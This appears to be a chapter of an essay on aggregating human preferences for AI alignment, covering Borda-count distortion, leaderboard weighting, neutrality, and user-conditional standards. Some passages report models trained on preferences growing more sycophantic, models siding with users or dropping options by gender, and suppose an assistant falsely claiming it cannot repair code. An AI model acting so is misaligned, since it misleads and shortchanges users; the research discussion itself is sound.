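Adding a response to the example of the 60 users who prefer A and the 40 who prefer B shows how this breaks the independence condition. Suppose the new response, D, is a clumsier version of B that everyone likes less than B. The 60 rank the responses A, B, D, and the 40 rank them B, D, A. A wins 60 per cent of the votes against each of the others, so its average is 60 per cent. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against D, so its average is 70 per cent. B is now ahead of A, although nobody has changed their mind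 about either. If D had been a clumsier version of A, A's lead over B would have grown. A company can therefore change whether A or B comes first by changing which other responses it includes in the comparison.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is an average of positions. For each user, we find the share of responses that a given response beats in her ranking, then average those shares across users. Moving a response from the bottom of someone's ranking to the top therefore counts the same whether she slightly prefers it or desperately needs it. The method in effect compares people's gains by treating these moves as equally valuable to everyone, though the developers may think they have avoided such comparisons.

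Their example is a company whose assistant advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on customers' votes teaches the assistant to mention the grant less. This saves most students a minor inconvenience, but some low-income students never find out how they could afford college.

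This doesn't mean developers should always give strong preferences more weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also found that the learned order agrees with average value under some conditions, such as when hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every response, as it might if raters were careless. That condition fails in the Pell Grant case because income affects how useful one particular response is.

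They proved that, in general, even unlimited comparisons are not enough to recover the order of average values. Raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences. One of the 40 who prefer B could rank A below a response she likes even less, to lower A's count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a model to predict a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others had judged harmlessness. When they trained one version of the model on both sets of votes, the features of the responses explained 53 per cent of the variation in scores, compared with 89 per cent for helpfulness alone and 77 per cent for harmlessness alone. Developers could use such a drop to find hidden disagreements, but they would still have to decide how to handle them, for instance whether to reject any response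 that some raters might score very badly.

### How much value can be lost

Gölz and colleagues asked how far below the best possible average a method can fall. They measure this by the method's *distortion*, which is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method achieves. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In the case of the 60 and the 40, choosing A by majority gives a distortion of 0.94/0.60, or about 1.57.

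They assume that people's votes are partly random, and that a user who values A at u(A) and B at u(B) picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(u(A) − u(B)))). Values run from 0 to 1, and β (beta) measures how reliably people pick what is better for them. Each user has a separate Bradley–Terry model, so users can have different needs.

Some randomness in people's choices is useful, because people waver more when they care less. Suppose β is 10. Each of the 60 people who slightly prefer A picks it only 73 per cent of the time, and the other 40 almost never pick it. A gets about 44 votes out of 100 and loses, as it should by average value. A wins only when β is above about 16, because the 60 then vote for it consistently enough. But the randomness helps only if people waver because the responses are nearly equal for them, and careless raters also waver, however much they have at stake.

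Even so, Gölz and colleagues show that some loss is unavoidable when each user makes only one comparison. Suppose β is 5, and 2.5 per cent of users get a value of 1 from one response and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from that response and 0.01 from each of the others. The few strong preferences then balance the many weak ones, so every comparison splits about 50 to 50. No method can identify the special response from these votes, even though its mean value is 0.025, about two and a half times that of any other.

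In the worst case, no method can guarantee a distortion below (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)). Gölz and colleagues also prove that the Borda count's distortion is never more than the square of this number:

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Loss no method can rule out | Upper limit for the Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
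| 10 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

When β is large, the Borda count's worst-case loss is at least roughly β, or about twice the unavoidable loss. Standard training can do much worse, because developers usually require the trained assistant to stay close to the model they started with. Under that constraint, the worst-case loss can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which responses to compare, it has no limit. Gölz and colleagues think this is a concern for Chatbot Arena, because it shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. But their bounds describe the worst populations they could construct, so the bounds don't prove that the site's top model is a bad choice for its actual users.

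Another method, *Nash learning from human feedback*, always achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other permitted mixture would beat in an average vote. In the three-way cycle, it would give users each of the responses A, B and C a third of the time. The guarantee covers the average over the whole population, but not the average for any particular group. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, imagine two equally common types of user who prefer opposite responses, each getting a value of 1 from their favourite and 0 from the other. Giving everyone the same mixture yields a mean value of one half, while giving each type its favourite yields a mean of 1.

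Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that extends the guarantee to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08 with their method, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Someone has to list the groups before training begins, and a group that isn't listed gets no guarantee of its own.

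All of these results measure loss by average value, which is appropriate only if users' values are comparable and the average is what matters. A company that cared most about the worst-served user would need a different measure.

### Letting users choose the weights

A leaderboard also averages over prompts. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied 135,634 votes on 53 models that LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) collected between April and July 2025. They sorted the prompts into 53 categories and compared the ranking of models in each category with the overall ranking.

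About 30 per cent of the prompts concerned programming and software, so programmers' needs had a large influence on the overall ranking. More than 1,000 prompts were just greetings, and users still picked a winner for 79 per cent of those. In some categories, such as home maintenance, the ranking was almost the same as the overall one, with a correlation above 0.93 (1 would mean identical rankings). In data processing and analysis, the correlation was only 0.60. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing.

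Jung and colleagues also looked at mathematics questions with a definite answer, where the jury theorem should be most useful. They had two AI models check the answers and kept the 2,143 comparisons on which the models agreed. When one answer was right and the other wrong, users chose the right one 74 per cent of the time. At that rate, a large panel would be very reliable if its members erred independently. But users tended to make mistakes on complex formulas and precise calculations, so on the hardest questions most of a panel might make the same mistake. When both answers were right, users still picked a winner 56 per cent of the time, perhaps because they preferred one style of explanation.

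The researchers then built a tool that lets people choose which categories to count and how much weight each gets, and see the ranking change. Ten people, most of whom worked with AI or studied it, used the tool to choose a model for a particular purpose. One, who was choosing a model for mathematics teaching, left out topics too advanced for the students and gave less weight to a model's trouble with comparing decimals, since students could probably manage that themselves. Another ignored a model that had won every comparison in one category, because there were too few comparisons.

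This tool lets people see a value choice that the usual ranking hides and make it themselves. But Jung and colleagues warn that users may choose weights that reflect narrow aims or their organisations' biases. The tool changes only the weights between categories, so within each category it still pools the votes of people with different needs, such as Ana and Ben.

### When people use the same word differently

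Researchers can ask people what they want instead of asking them to choose between responses. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed the answers PRISM's 1,500 participants gave when asked how an AI model should always behave. The answers averaged about 40 words. One of the researchers labelled all of them using a list of values adapted from earlier research. An AI model also labelled them all, and a second person independently labelled a tenth of them.

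Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, followed by friendly helpfulness at 23 per cent, and usefulness and politeness at 22 per cent each. But participants had different ideas of truthfulness. Some wanted the model to present all sides and let them decide. Others wanted it to rely on experts or peer-reviewed research, and a few wanted it to state unpopular views they thought others were suppressing. An answer that follows the expert consensus might satisfy the second group and annoy the last, even though both asked for the truth.

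On some questions, participants wanted opposite things. Of the 15 per cent who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57 per cent wanted it to, 33 per cent did not, and the rest had mixed views. Of the 11 per cent who mentioned limits on what a model will say, 65 per cent wanted them and 23 per cent objected. If we scored these opinions from −1 to 1 and averaged them, we would get a mildly positive number for both questions, although few participants asked for a model that is mildly human or mildly restricted. Many also attached conditions that a vote between two responses cannot record, such as that a model should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

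Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture such conflicting wishes. That seems right, but they studied what people asked for and did not train a reward model to see what it would miss. The percentages also count only what people thought to mention. Someone who didn't mention politeness may have taken it for granted. The figure of 49 per cent doesn't mean that truthfulness matters twice as much as friendliness, because the researchers counted mentions and did not ask how much each value mattered.

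The labels also involve judgement. The two people's labels had an agreement of 0.49, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They differed over how to understand labels such as "helpful", much as raters do. The study shows differences that an average would hide, but its authors had to make similar choices in deciding which answers belonged under the same label. The study does not settle how a company should weigh the reported wishes.

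### Approval from both sides

A company could also require a response to win approval from people who disagree with each other. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes this as a definition of political neutrality. The definition excludes any response if another would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The remaining responses form the *Pareto frontier*, and the neutral response is the one of these for which the two sides' approval is most nearly equal.

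To test the idea, they chose 20 divisive American issues and collected 200 questions about them from the website Reddit. Five AI models answered each question in their usual way, and one of them, GPT-5.4, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a paragraph from each. The researchers recruited 7,434 people in the United States, who gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each. They converted approval to a scale from 0 to 1. These are the averages for GPT-5.4 over all 20 issues:

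| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

By this definition, the balanced answer was the most neutral of the eight on 60 per cent of the issues, and no other kind of answer was the most neutral on more than 15 per cent. People's approval was not much lower for a balanced answer than for one that took their side. The drop was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 per cent for the conservative side on abortion.

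If the two sides were equally large, a plain average would also favour the balanced answer in this table. But if nine in ten raters were liberals, the answer written for liberals would average 0.72 and the balanced one 0.69, although nobody's opinion had changed. Stray and colleagues' measure doesn't depend on how many people from each side take part, which helps when one side is more likely to use a website or answer a survey.

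However, giving two sides equal weight whatever their size is also a value choice, as Stray and colleagues acknowledge. Someone might prefer to weight each side's approval by its numbers. Their definition can also favour a response that one side likes much less and the other likes only slightly more. Suppose one response gets 0.66 from both sides, and another gets 0.65 from conservatives and 0.80 from liberals. Both could be on the frontier, and the definition favours the first, although it lowers liberal approval by 0.14 to raise conservative approval by 0.01. Anyone who cared about total approval would choose the second. The researchers also tried measuring balance by the ratio between the two sides' approval, and by the approval of the less satisfied side. They got similar results, so the exact formula mattered little for these answers.

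They made other choices before anyone rated an answer. They decided which survey question best captured each dispute, and so who was on which side. They also assumed that both sides use the approval scale in the same way. Because they state these decisions, other people can repeat the study with different ones, which gives the study some procedural objectivity. But the study measures approval, and both sides might approve of an answer that misleads them.

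Stray and colleagues chose disputes about values over disputes about facts, and they don't claim that every AI system should be neutral. Some participants rejected the idea of balance. After reading a balanced answer about school vouchers, one replied that the issue did not have two sides and that supporters of vouchers were wrong. The company can't answer that objection by pointing out that those supporters liked the response.

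## Can one standard give different verdicts for different users?

A score averaged over many users puts responses A and B in the same order for everybody, so it is wrong for either Ana or Ben. But a standard can give them different verdicts without making each of them the only judge of what serves them. Doctors solve a similar problem with dosing rules. If the rule for a medicine is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, a 15-kilogram child should get 150 milligrams and a 70-kilogram adult should get 700. The same rule gives both doses, and a nurse who gives the child 700 milligrams has made a mistake even if she and the child both believe the dose is right.

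A *user-conditional standard* is a rule of this kind for AI responses. We can write it as a scoring function S(r, u, c), where r is the response, u is the set of facts about the user, and c is the context, such as the prompt and any deadline. Response B is better for Ana than response A if B scores higher when u describes Ana. A reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and the response has no u, so if Ana and Ben send the same prompt, it gives a response the same score for both. With u included, Ana and Ben can each accept the verdicts for both of them, just as both patients can accept both doses.

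People with different theories of a person's good can all use this form. A subjectivist would include what the user wants among the facts. Someone who thinks skill is good for everybody could leave those wants out, but would still need to know what the user can already do, because a hint about a familiar fault teaches her nothing.

### A rubric for Ana and Ben

A short rubric for requests to repair code might look like this:

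1. A response that says anything false about the fault scores 0.
2. Otherwise, it gets 4 points if the user can have working code by the time they need it.
3. It gets 3 points if the user wants to learn to find such faults, and it gives them enough help to make the repair themselves without making it for them.
4. It gets 1 point if the user can finish within ten minutes.

Suppose both responses are accurate. Ana's program is due on Friday, and she would need an hour with the hint. Ben would need half an hour with it but has only ten minutes.

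| | A for Ana | B for Ana | A for Ben | B for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working code in time | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Practice the user wants | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Done within ten minutes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 7 | 5 | 0 |

Under the same four lines, B scores higher for Ana and A scores higher for Ben. The lines also contain a judgement about how much a free evening is worth. If finishing quickly earned 4 points instead of 1, A would beat B for Ana by 8 to 7. Someone has to choose those points, and the rubric can't justify the choice.

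### Four tests

We can test in four ways whether a user-conditional standard deserves to be called objective:

- *The user can be wrong about the verdict.* If her own rating decides the score, she can't be.
- *Assessors with the same facts agree.* Two people who know Ana's deadline and goals should reach the same total.
- *The verdict predicts later benefit.* Users should do better with the responses that score higher for them.
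- *Nobody fitted the rule to the verdict they wanted.* A company that has already seen the responses could choose the points so that its own product wins.

A rule can pass some of these tests and fail others. Anyone can apply the rule "the longer response is better", and a user can be wrong about which response is longer, but the longer one may not help her. An experienced tutor's hunches might predict very well what will help Ana, although no other tutor could reproduce them. Our rubric allows Ana to be wrong, since her star rating is not one of its inputs. We would need evidence to tell whether it passes the other tests.

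### Do assessors with the same facts agree?

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests AI models on health questions using criteria written by physicians. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether particular answers met 34 shared criteria. In most cases two physicians applied the same criterion to the same answer, and physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of all cases. They said the criterion was met 77 per cent of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would disagree in about 35 per cent of cases, so the criteria produced more agreement than chance would, but far from complete agreement.

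Missing facts mattered more to the physicians' disagreements than differences in how strict they were. Which physician gave a mark explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in marks. Physicians had separately labelled some of the questions by why the answer might be uncertain. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a question lacked context or was ambiguous as when nothing was uncertain, but no higher when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself. When context was missing, one physician may have pictured a healthy adult asking the question while another pictured someone pregnant.

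A user-conditional standard would supply such facts, so it should reduce this kind of disagreement. But we shouldn't expect a large reduction, because Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing or ambiguous information explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in disagreement. No one tested this directly by adding the missing facts and asking the physicians to grade the answers again.

A shared rubric can work much worse than this. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked experts to score 307 AI-generated product ideas for qualities such as technical validity and market size. Every level of each scale had a written description, but agreement was often close to chance and sometimes worse. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among experts on natural language processing was 0.48 for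 market size but −0.23 for whether businesses needed the product.

Hirota and colleagues report that experts agreed more about which ideas were in the better half. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because one of the reported average scores is no higher than random picks would produce. They scored each pair of experts by dividing the number of ideas both had picked by the number that at least one had picked, so two people who each picked half the ideas at random would score about 0.33.

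The researchers then tested three kinds of AI judge. One saw only the rubric. An *aggregate* judge also saw examples of scores from other experts, and a *personalised* judge saw examples from the expert whose scores it had to predict. When each had nine examples, the ideas that the personalised judge rated high on technical validity had an overlap of 0.71 with the expert's choices, compared with 0.59 for the aggregate judge. The personalised judge also did better on four of the other five qualities, but worse on innovativeness, where it scored 0.72 and the aggregate judge scored 0.76. Judges that saw only the rubric often agreed with the experts no better than chance.

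Much of the disagreement therefore came from experts who consistently used different thresholds. One idea was to use a patented screen-customisation method for electronic medical records. An expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, as did the judge given that expert's other scores, while the aggregate judge gave it 4. Both judges described the idea as a plausible extension of the patent, but they differed over how surprising an idea has to be to count as innovative.

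These judges are personalised to the *assessor*, whereas a user-conditional standard uses facts about the person who is supposed to benefit. A dose should depend on the patient's weight, not on her doctor's temperament. If two assessors know that Ben has ten minutes and still disagree about which response serves him, copying each assessor's habits preserves the disagreement. It would be better to give the assessors worked examples of each score, or to replace a word like "innovative" with something they can check. Under our rubric, assessors judge whether the user can have working code in time, which they can check with a clock. They would have more trouble agreeing on what counts as "enough help".

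The assessor and the user can also be the same person. In *SenseJudge*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three people to choose the better response in each of 1,000 pairs, on subjects from mathematics to role-play. In each subject, an AI model read ten of these choices and wrote a statement of preference to explain each. The researchers kept the combination of statements that best reproduced those ten choices and used it to judge other pairs. Four AI judges agreed with people's choices 60 to 67 per cent of the time without the statements, and 68 to 73 per cent of the time with them.

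That is a useful gain from a few examples, though with only three people we can't tell how far it would extend to others. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with 1,079 people, who rated which values they saw in social media posts. Everyone agreed that a post about invisible disabilities expressed concern for others, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. After a little calibration to each person, a model's ratings matched that person's better than the consensus did, and much better than other people's ratings did.

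In both studies, the model succeeds when it matches what the person herself would say. This is a reasonable way to find out how she reacts to a post. But if Ana keeps choosing finished code that teaches her nothing, a perfect judge of this kind will keep choosing it for her. Because it is designed to match her judgements, it can never show that one of them was wrong.

### How much do facts about the user change the verdict?

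In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues scored AI advice on health and money by a standard that users can be wrong about. In their opening example, someone asks how to get in shape for a big event, and an AI model suggests eating slightly less than usual and exercising several times a week. This is sensible for a healthy 27-year-old runner with plenty of friends, but it could be dangerous for an isolated 17-year-old girl who has just finished treatment for anorexia, even if she likes the advice.

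The researchers collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to questions that anybody might ask. People with professional experience in health care or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary users with low, medium or high vulnerability, covering 14 facts such as income, debts and health. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3, then scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 7, once without knowing who had asked and once for each profile. These are the average scores for GPT-5's answers:

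| | User unknown | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 5.1 | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Money | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

On this scale, 5 means safe and 3 means somewhat unsafe. The pattern was the same for the other two models. A judge without information about the user gave safety scores that were slightly too low for people with few problems and much too high for people with many.

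No human expert checked the AI judge's scores. Kempermann and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the same pattern appeared across three models and two subjects, but one judge scored all the answers, so any bias it had would affect all the results. It might, for example, mark down any advice to users described as poor and ill. To check this, clinicians could write the best answer they can for the 17-year-old. If the judge still gave it a 3, the problem would be in the judge.

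Users can also include facts about themselves in their questions. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts from the profile to the question, collected new answers, and scored them with the full profile in view. With five facts, the scores for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still about a point below what a judge without the profile would have given. Choosing the facts that professionals considered most relevant worked no better than choosing the ones users said they would mention, because the two lists were nearly the same. For health questions, they shared an average of 4.5 of their top five facts.

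### Training a model on one person's preferences

PRISM's participants had rated AI models' answers in 2023, which gave researchers an opportunity to train models on individual people's judgements and then ask those same people for their verdict. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 participants from 52 countries in 2025 and had each of them compare four models without knowing which was which:

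- The *generic* model was a small model from Meta, Llama 3.1, with no further training.
- The *pooled* model was the same model after training on the preferences of PRISM's participants together.
- The *personalised* model had similar training, but it also learned a short string of numbers for each participant, which the software placed before her messages.
- The *prompted* model had no extra training. It received a written description of the participant, consisting of her demographic details and, for half the participants, a summary of her preferences. Some participants got a larger version of Llama here.

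Each participant held four sets of conversations, one about anything she liked and the others about her values, a controversial subject and her emotional wellbeing. In each set, she typed an opening message, saw answers from four models and picked her favourite. She then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated each conversation from 0 to 100, and said how much she would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

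| Model | Share of first choices | Rating compared with the generic model | Weekly price compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | – | – |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

People clearly preferred the two models trained on preferences. Using a person's *own* preferences rather than pooled ones added only about 1.5 points out of 100. When participants ranked the models after the full conversations, there was no detectable difference in how often the personalised and pooled models came first.

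Kirk and colleagues suggest that people want more similar things from an assistant than their disagreements imply. The pooled model may also have adapted to individuals indirectly by learning what works for each topic, since people tend to raise topics they care about. Old data is a less likely explanation, because 92 per cent of participants who were shown their 2023 descriptions of a good assistant agreed that these still reflected what they wanted. The poor result for written descriptions may not hold for larger models or better prompts, since the researchers used fairly small models and did not try to find the best prompts.

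Part of the advantage came from length. The trained models gave longer first answers, and each extra 100 characters was associated with about 1.6 times the odds of being selected. The personalised model still beat the generic one after the researchers controlled for length, while the pooled model lost more of its lead.

An AI grader also scored the models' behaviour from 1 to 10. The two trained models scored 0.50 higher than the other two for sycophancy, 0.63 higher for seeking a relationship with the user, and 0.46 higher for giving specific answers. With length and the other traits held constant, an extra point of specificity was associated with a participant rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 points for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. If these associations are causal, the rise in specificity added about 2.2 points to the trained models' ratings, and the rise in sycophancy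 added about 1.1. Training on preferences seems to have made the models more specific, which probably helped people, and more sycophantic, which may not have. The pooled model changed in the same way, so personalisation alone doesn't explain the change.

Inconsistency in participants' own judgements also limited what any personalised model could achieve. A participant's highest-rated model was also the one she ranked first only 68.8 per cent of the time, even though she gave both verdicts in the same session. GPT-4o did much worse when it simulated each participant from her profile. Shown the real conversations, it picked her favourite 40.1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It could recover the overall ranking of the models, or come close, so a company that checked only that ranking might wrongly conclude that it could predict what individuals want.

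### Side effects of a user profile

An assistant that knows facts about a user can use them badly. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a user profile, a set of past conversations, both or neither. On average, the models' scores worsened by 45.9 per cent for bringing up irrelevant personal facts, 41.7 per cent for leaving out useful options and 61.7 per cent for siding with the user, mostly because of the profile.

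The figures for irrelevant facts exaggerate the problem a little, because a model without a profile has almost no personal facts to bring up and so gets a nearly perfect score. More surprisingly, GPT-5.4 mentioned fewer useful options when it had the user's profile. The researchers listed possible answers to requests for advice and marked those useful to a particular user. GPT-5.4 mentioned 87 per cent of these without the user's profile and 34 per cent with it. The options it left out varied with attributes such as the user's age and gender.

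Someone asking for advice may want three good suggestions rather than fifteen, so a shorter list is not always worse. But a model that drops an option because the user is a woman has not shortened the list for her benefit. To detect such omissions, Wang and colleagues had to specify what would be useful to each user, so their standard already depended on the user. They used an AI model to do the marking, and six human annotators accepted its lists about 84 per cent of the time.

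In another experiment, reversing the preference in the user's profile switched the models' answers to the opposite side of the question 94.8 per cent of the time. This suggests a check on any user-conditional standard. Changing Ana's goal from learning to finishing quickly should change the verdict on a hint, but changing only her opinion about what is causing the fault should not change the verdict on an explanation of the fault.

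Telling the models to consider first whether the personal facts were needed largely stopped some of them from mentioning irrelevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's score on that measure rose from 16 to 91 out of 100. But its share of useful options rose only from 31 to 39 per cent, so it was apparently still narrowing its answers without mentioning the user.

### Testing a standard on later benefit

None of these researchers checked their verdicts against what happened to users afterwards. HealthBench's physicians judged the answers, but nobody followed patients who had acted on them. The vulnerable users in the study of health and financial advice were imaginary. PRISM-X's participants were real, but they gave their verdicts at the end of a conversation.

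A trial could fill this gap. Researchers would write the rubric, then ask new users about their goals and deadlines. They would select the users for whom the rubric's top-scoring response differs from the pooled favourite, since only these users can help decide between the two. They would randomly assign each user one of the two responses and measure, a week later, how well the user had met the goals stated at the start. If users who got the rubric's response did no better, the rubric would have failed, even if assessors agreed closely about how to apply it.

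Setting the rubric first matters because it is easy to fit a rule to a result unintentionally. In Li and colleagues' method, ten statements of preference can form 1,023 combinations, and some will match ten choices by luck. The researchers therefore tested the chosen combination on pairs they had not used to select it. Kempermann and colleagues repeatedly revised their AI judge's instructions after reading its reasoning on trial cases, to correct misreadings and inconsistent logic. But revising a judge until its reasoning looks right may also move it towards the result the researchers expect. They published their code and data, so others can apply the final instructions to new users and see whether the gap remains.

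### Is it still one rule?

As we add more facts about the user, fewer people will share all of them, and Ana's verdict may end up applying only to her. Critics could then say that the "standard" is a list of single cases presented as a function. A company could even write "If the user is Ana, choose B; if the user is Ben, choose A", which would fit our example perfectly.

That list would give no verdict for the next user. A proper rule describes people only by general facts about them, so it must give the same verdict for anyone else who wants to learn, has until Friday, and would need an hour with a hint. Many different verdicts are not a problem in themselves. If no two patients weigh the same, the dosing rule gives each a different dose, but it still contains only one number, which doctors can test on patients who had no part in setting it.

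The objection is stronger when a rule uses many facts about users and its makers have data on few people. Fourteen yes-or-no facts divide users into 16,384 types. Even if every participant in PRISM-X were of a different type, about 97 per cent of the types would have no participant. The rule's makers would have to guess how the facts combine, and could rarely check their guesses. They should therefore add a fact only if it improves predictions for new users, just as a dosing rule might include kidney function but not eye colour.

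They should also be able to say what each fact is. Ana can correct a company that has recorded the wrong deadline, but not a string of numbers that a model learned from her past ratings. The personalised model in PRISM-X may have captured something real about each participant, but nobody could use it to explain to participants why one response was better for them than another.

### When nobody knows the facts

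A company often won't know what a user needs, and she may not want to tell it. This limits how well the company can apply the standard, but it doesn't make the verdict any less true. Similarly, there is a right dose for an unconscious patient even if his doctor can't weigh him to work it out.

When the assistant can't tell whether a user is like Ana or like Ben, it can sometimes choose between A and B by estimating how likely each is. By our rubric, A scores 5 for either kind of user, while B scores 7 for someone like Ana and 0 for someone like Ben. If p is the probability that the user is like Ana, B's expected score is 7p, so the assistant should offer B only if p is more than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. This again assumes that a point is worth as much to one kind of user as to the other.

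The assistant can also ask the user, "Do you need this working now?" Ben can answer in two seconds, and his answer gives most of the information needed to apply the rubric. Or the assistant can give the hint first and the code further down, although Ana will probably scroll down to the code when she is tired. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed in 30 per cent of cases over criteria about when an assistant should ask for more context, more often than over any other kind of criterion.

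People seem to mind less when they supply the facts themselves. On a scale from 0 to 100, PRISM-X's participants rated the acceptability of methods that rely on a user's stated preferences or ratings at 74 on average, and methods that draw on information like chat history, demographic details or psychological traits at 53. Asking users works well for a rule about deadlines, which most people will happily mention. It is harder for the girl who has had anorexia, who may prefer not to tell a company, and asking everyone about eating disorders before discussing exercise would be tiresome. When advice could seriously harm a few people, a company may do better to choose an answer that is acceptable for all users, even if it is slightly too cautious for the runner.

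### Inheriting users' mistakes

Perhaps the most serious objection is that developers usually learn what suits a user from her preferences. If Ana wrongly believes that reading a repair teaches her as much as making one, a standard fitted to her choices alone will contain the same mistake. Its verdicts will then look like independent confirmation that she was right. Pooling her choices with other people's might have cancelled out the error.

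Developers can reduce this problem if their rule relies on Ana only for what she can judge well, such as what she wants to achieve, how tired she is, and whether she enjoyed working from a hint. She is much worse at predicting how much she will remember next week, so the rule would base that prediction on the results of other students with similar experience.

Her goals can be mistaken too. Her tutor's presence may prompt her to say she wants to learn, or she may have confused wanting to be a programmer with wanting programmers to admire her. Asking her again on another day would catch some of these mistakes, and an objective list theorist would want to correct more of them than a subjectivist would.

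Separating goals from predictions can also produce verdicts that the user doesn't expect. Suppose Ana asks for a hint because she wants to learn, but students like her learn just as much in a quarter of the time by reading repaired code and then explaining it in their own words. The standard should then favour giving her the repaired code and asking her to explain it, even though she asked for a hint.

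## Who should decide what counts as helping someone?

The assistant could give Ana the hint she asked for anyway, tell her that similar students learn faster from repaired code and let her choose, or give her the code and the exercise without asking. If all she wants is to learn, telling her about the evidence will probably settle the matter. But if her wishes conflict, better evidence won't show which one the assistant should act on or who has the right to choose.

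### What the facts leave open

Suppose a company has followed thousands of students like Ana for years. It knows that finished code will satisfy her present wish for a free evening, and that a hint will do more for her considered goal, set at the start of term, of learning to debug. It also knows that students with her temperament tend to be happier five years later if they give up programming. If the assistant should serve her long-run well-being, perhaps it should suggest changing course, which she has not asked about and might resent. The company can measure how well each response serves her present wishes, her considered goals and her long-run well-being, but its measurements don't show which of these the assistant should serve.

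Asking what Ana would want if she were fully informed would not always spare the company the choice. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that this question helps when people's preferences change because they have learned something. But preferences also drift, adapt to hardship, or change because someone deliberately takes up a new way of life, and the later preferences are then no better informed than the earlier ones. The company could give some weight to the wishes of Ana's past, present and future selves, but someone would have to set the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that this treats her as a series of separate selves and ignores the unity of her life.

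### Knowledge and authority

A doctor may know that an operation would be best for a patient and still have no right to perform it without the patient's consent. People can also have authority without knowledge. Ana's tutor may require everyone on his course to start from hints, because they accepted his rules when they enrolled, and he keeps that authority even if he is wrong about how Ana learns. Her neighbour may be right about how she learns, but he has no right to lock away her laptop to make her practise. Evidence can show what would benefit Ana, but the right to act on it has to come from something else, such as her consent, a role she has accepted, or a law.

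Someone acts *paternalistically* when he interferes with another person's choices for her good, without her consent. People often object that outsiders misjudge what is good for her, because they know less about her aims and don't live with the consequences of their mistakes. Better data weakens this objection. But paternalism also seems wrong when the outsider is right, because he treats an adult as though her decisions about her own life didn't matter. The neighbour wrongs Ana by locking up her laptop even if she passes her exam as a result.

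It is harder to say when an assistant acts paternalistically. If it declines to write Ana's code, she can still use another assistant or make the repair herself, and companies have no general duty to provide every service people want. The refusal is closer to interference if her college allows only this assistant. It also matters whether the assistant is open with her. If it pretended that it couldn't repair the function, it would be controlling her choice by deceiving her. It could instead use what it knows honestly, by reminding her that on Monday she wanted to practise and asking whether she still wants the finished code.

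### Mixed claims

A company could try to stay out of these disputes by reporting only what it has found, for example that its assistant helps students. But this sentence already contains a view about what students ought to gain. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls such sentences *mixed claims*. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a statistical relation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement. (Prudential values concern what is good for a person herself.)

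One of her examples is that long commutes are associated with lower well-being. Psychologists who test this have to decide whether well-being means having more pleasant emotions than unpleasant ones, being satisfied with one's life, or functioning well, with strengths such as competence and a sense of meaning. Researchers may make this choice without noticing, by using their field's usual questionnaire.

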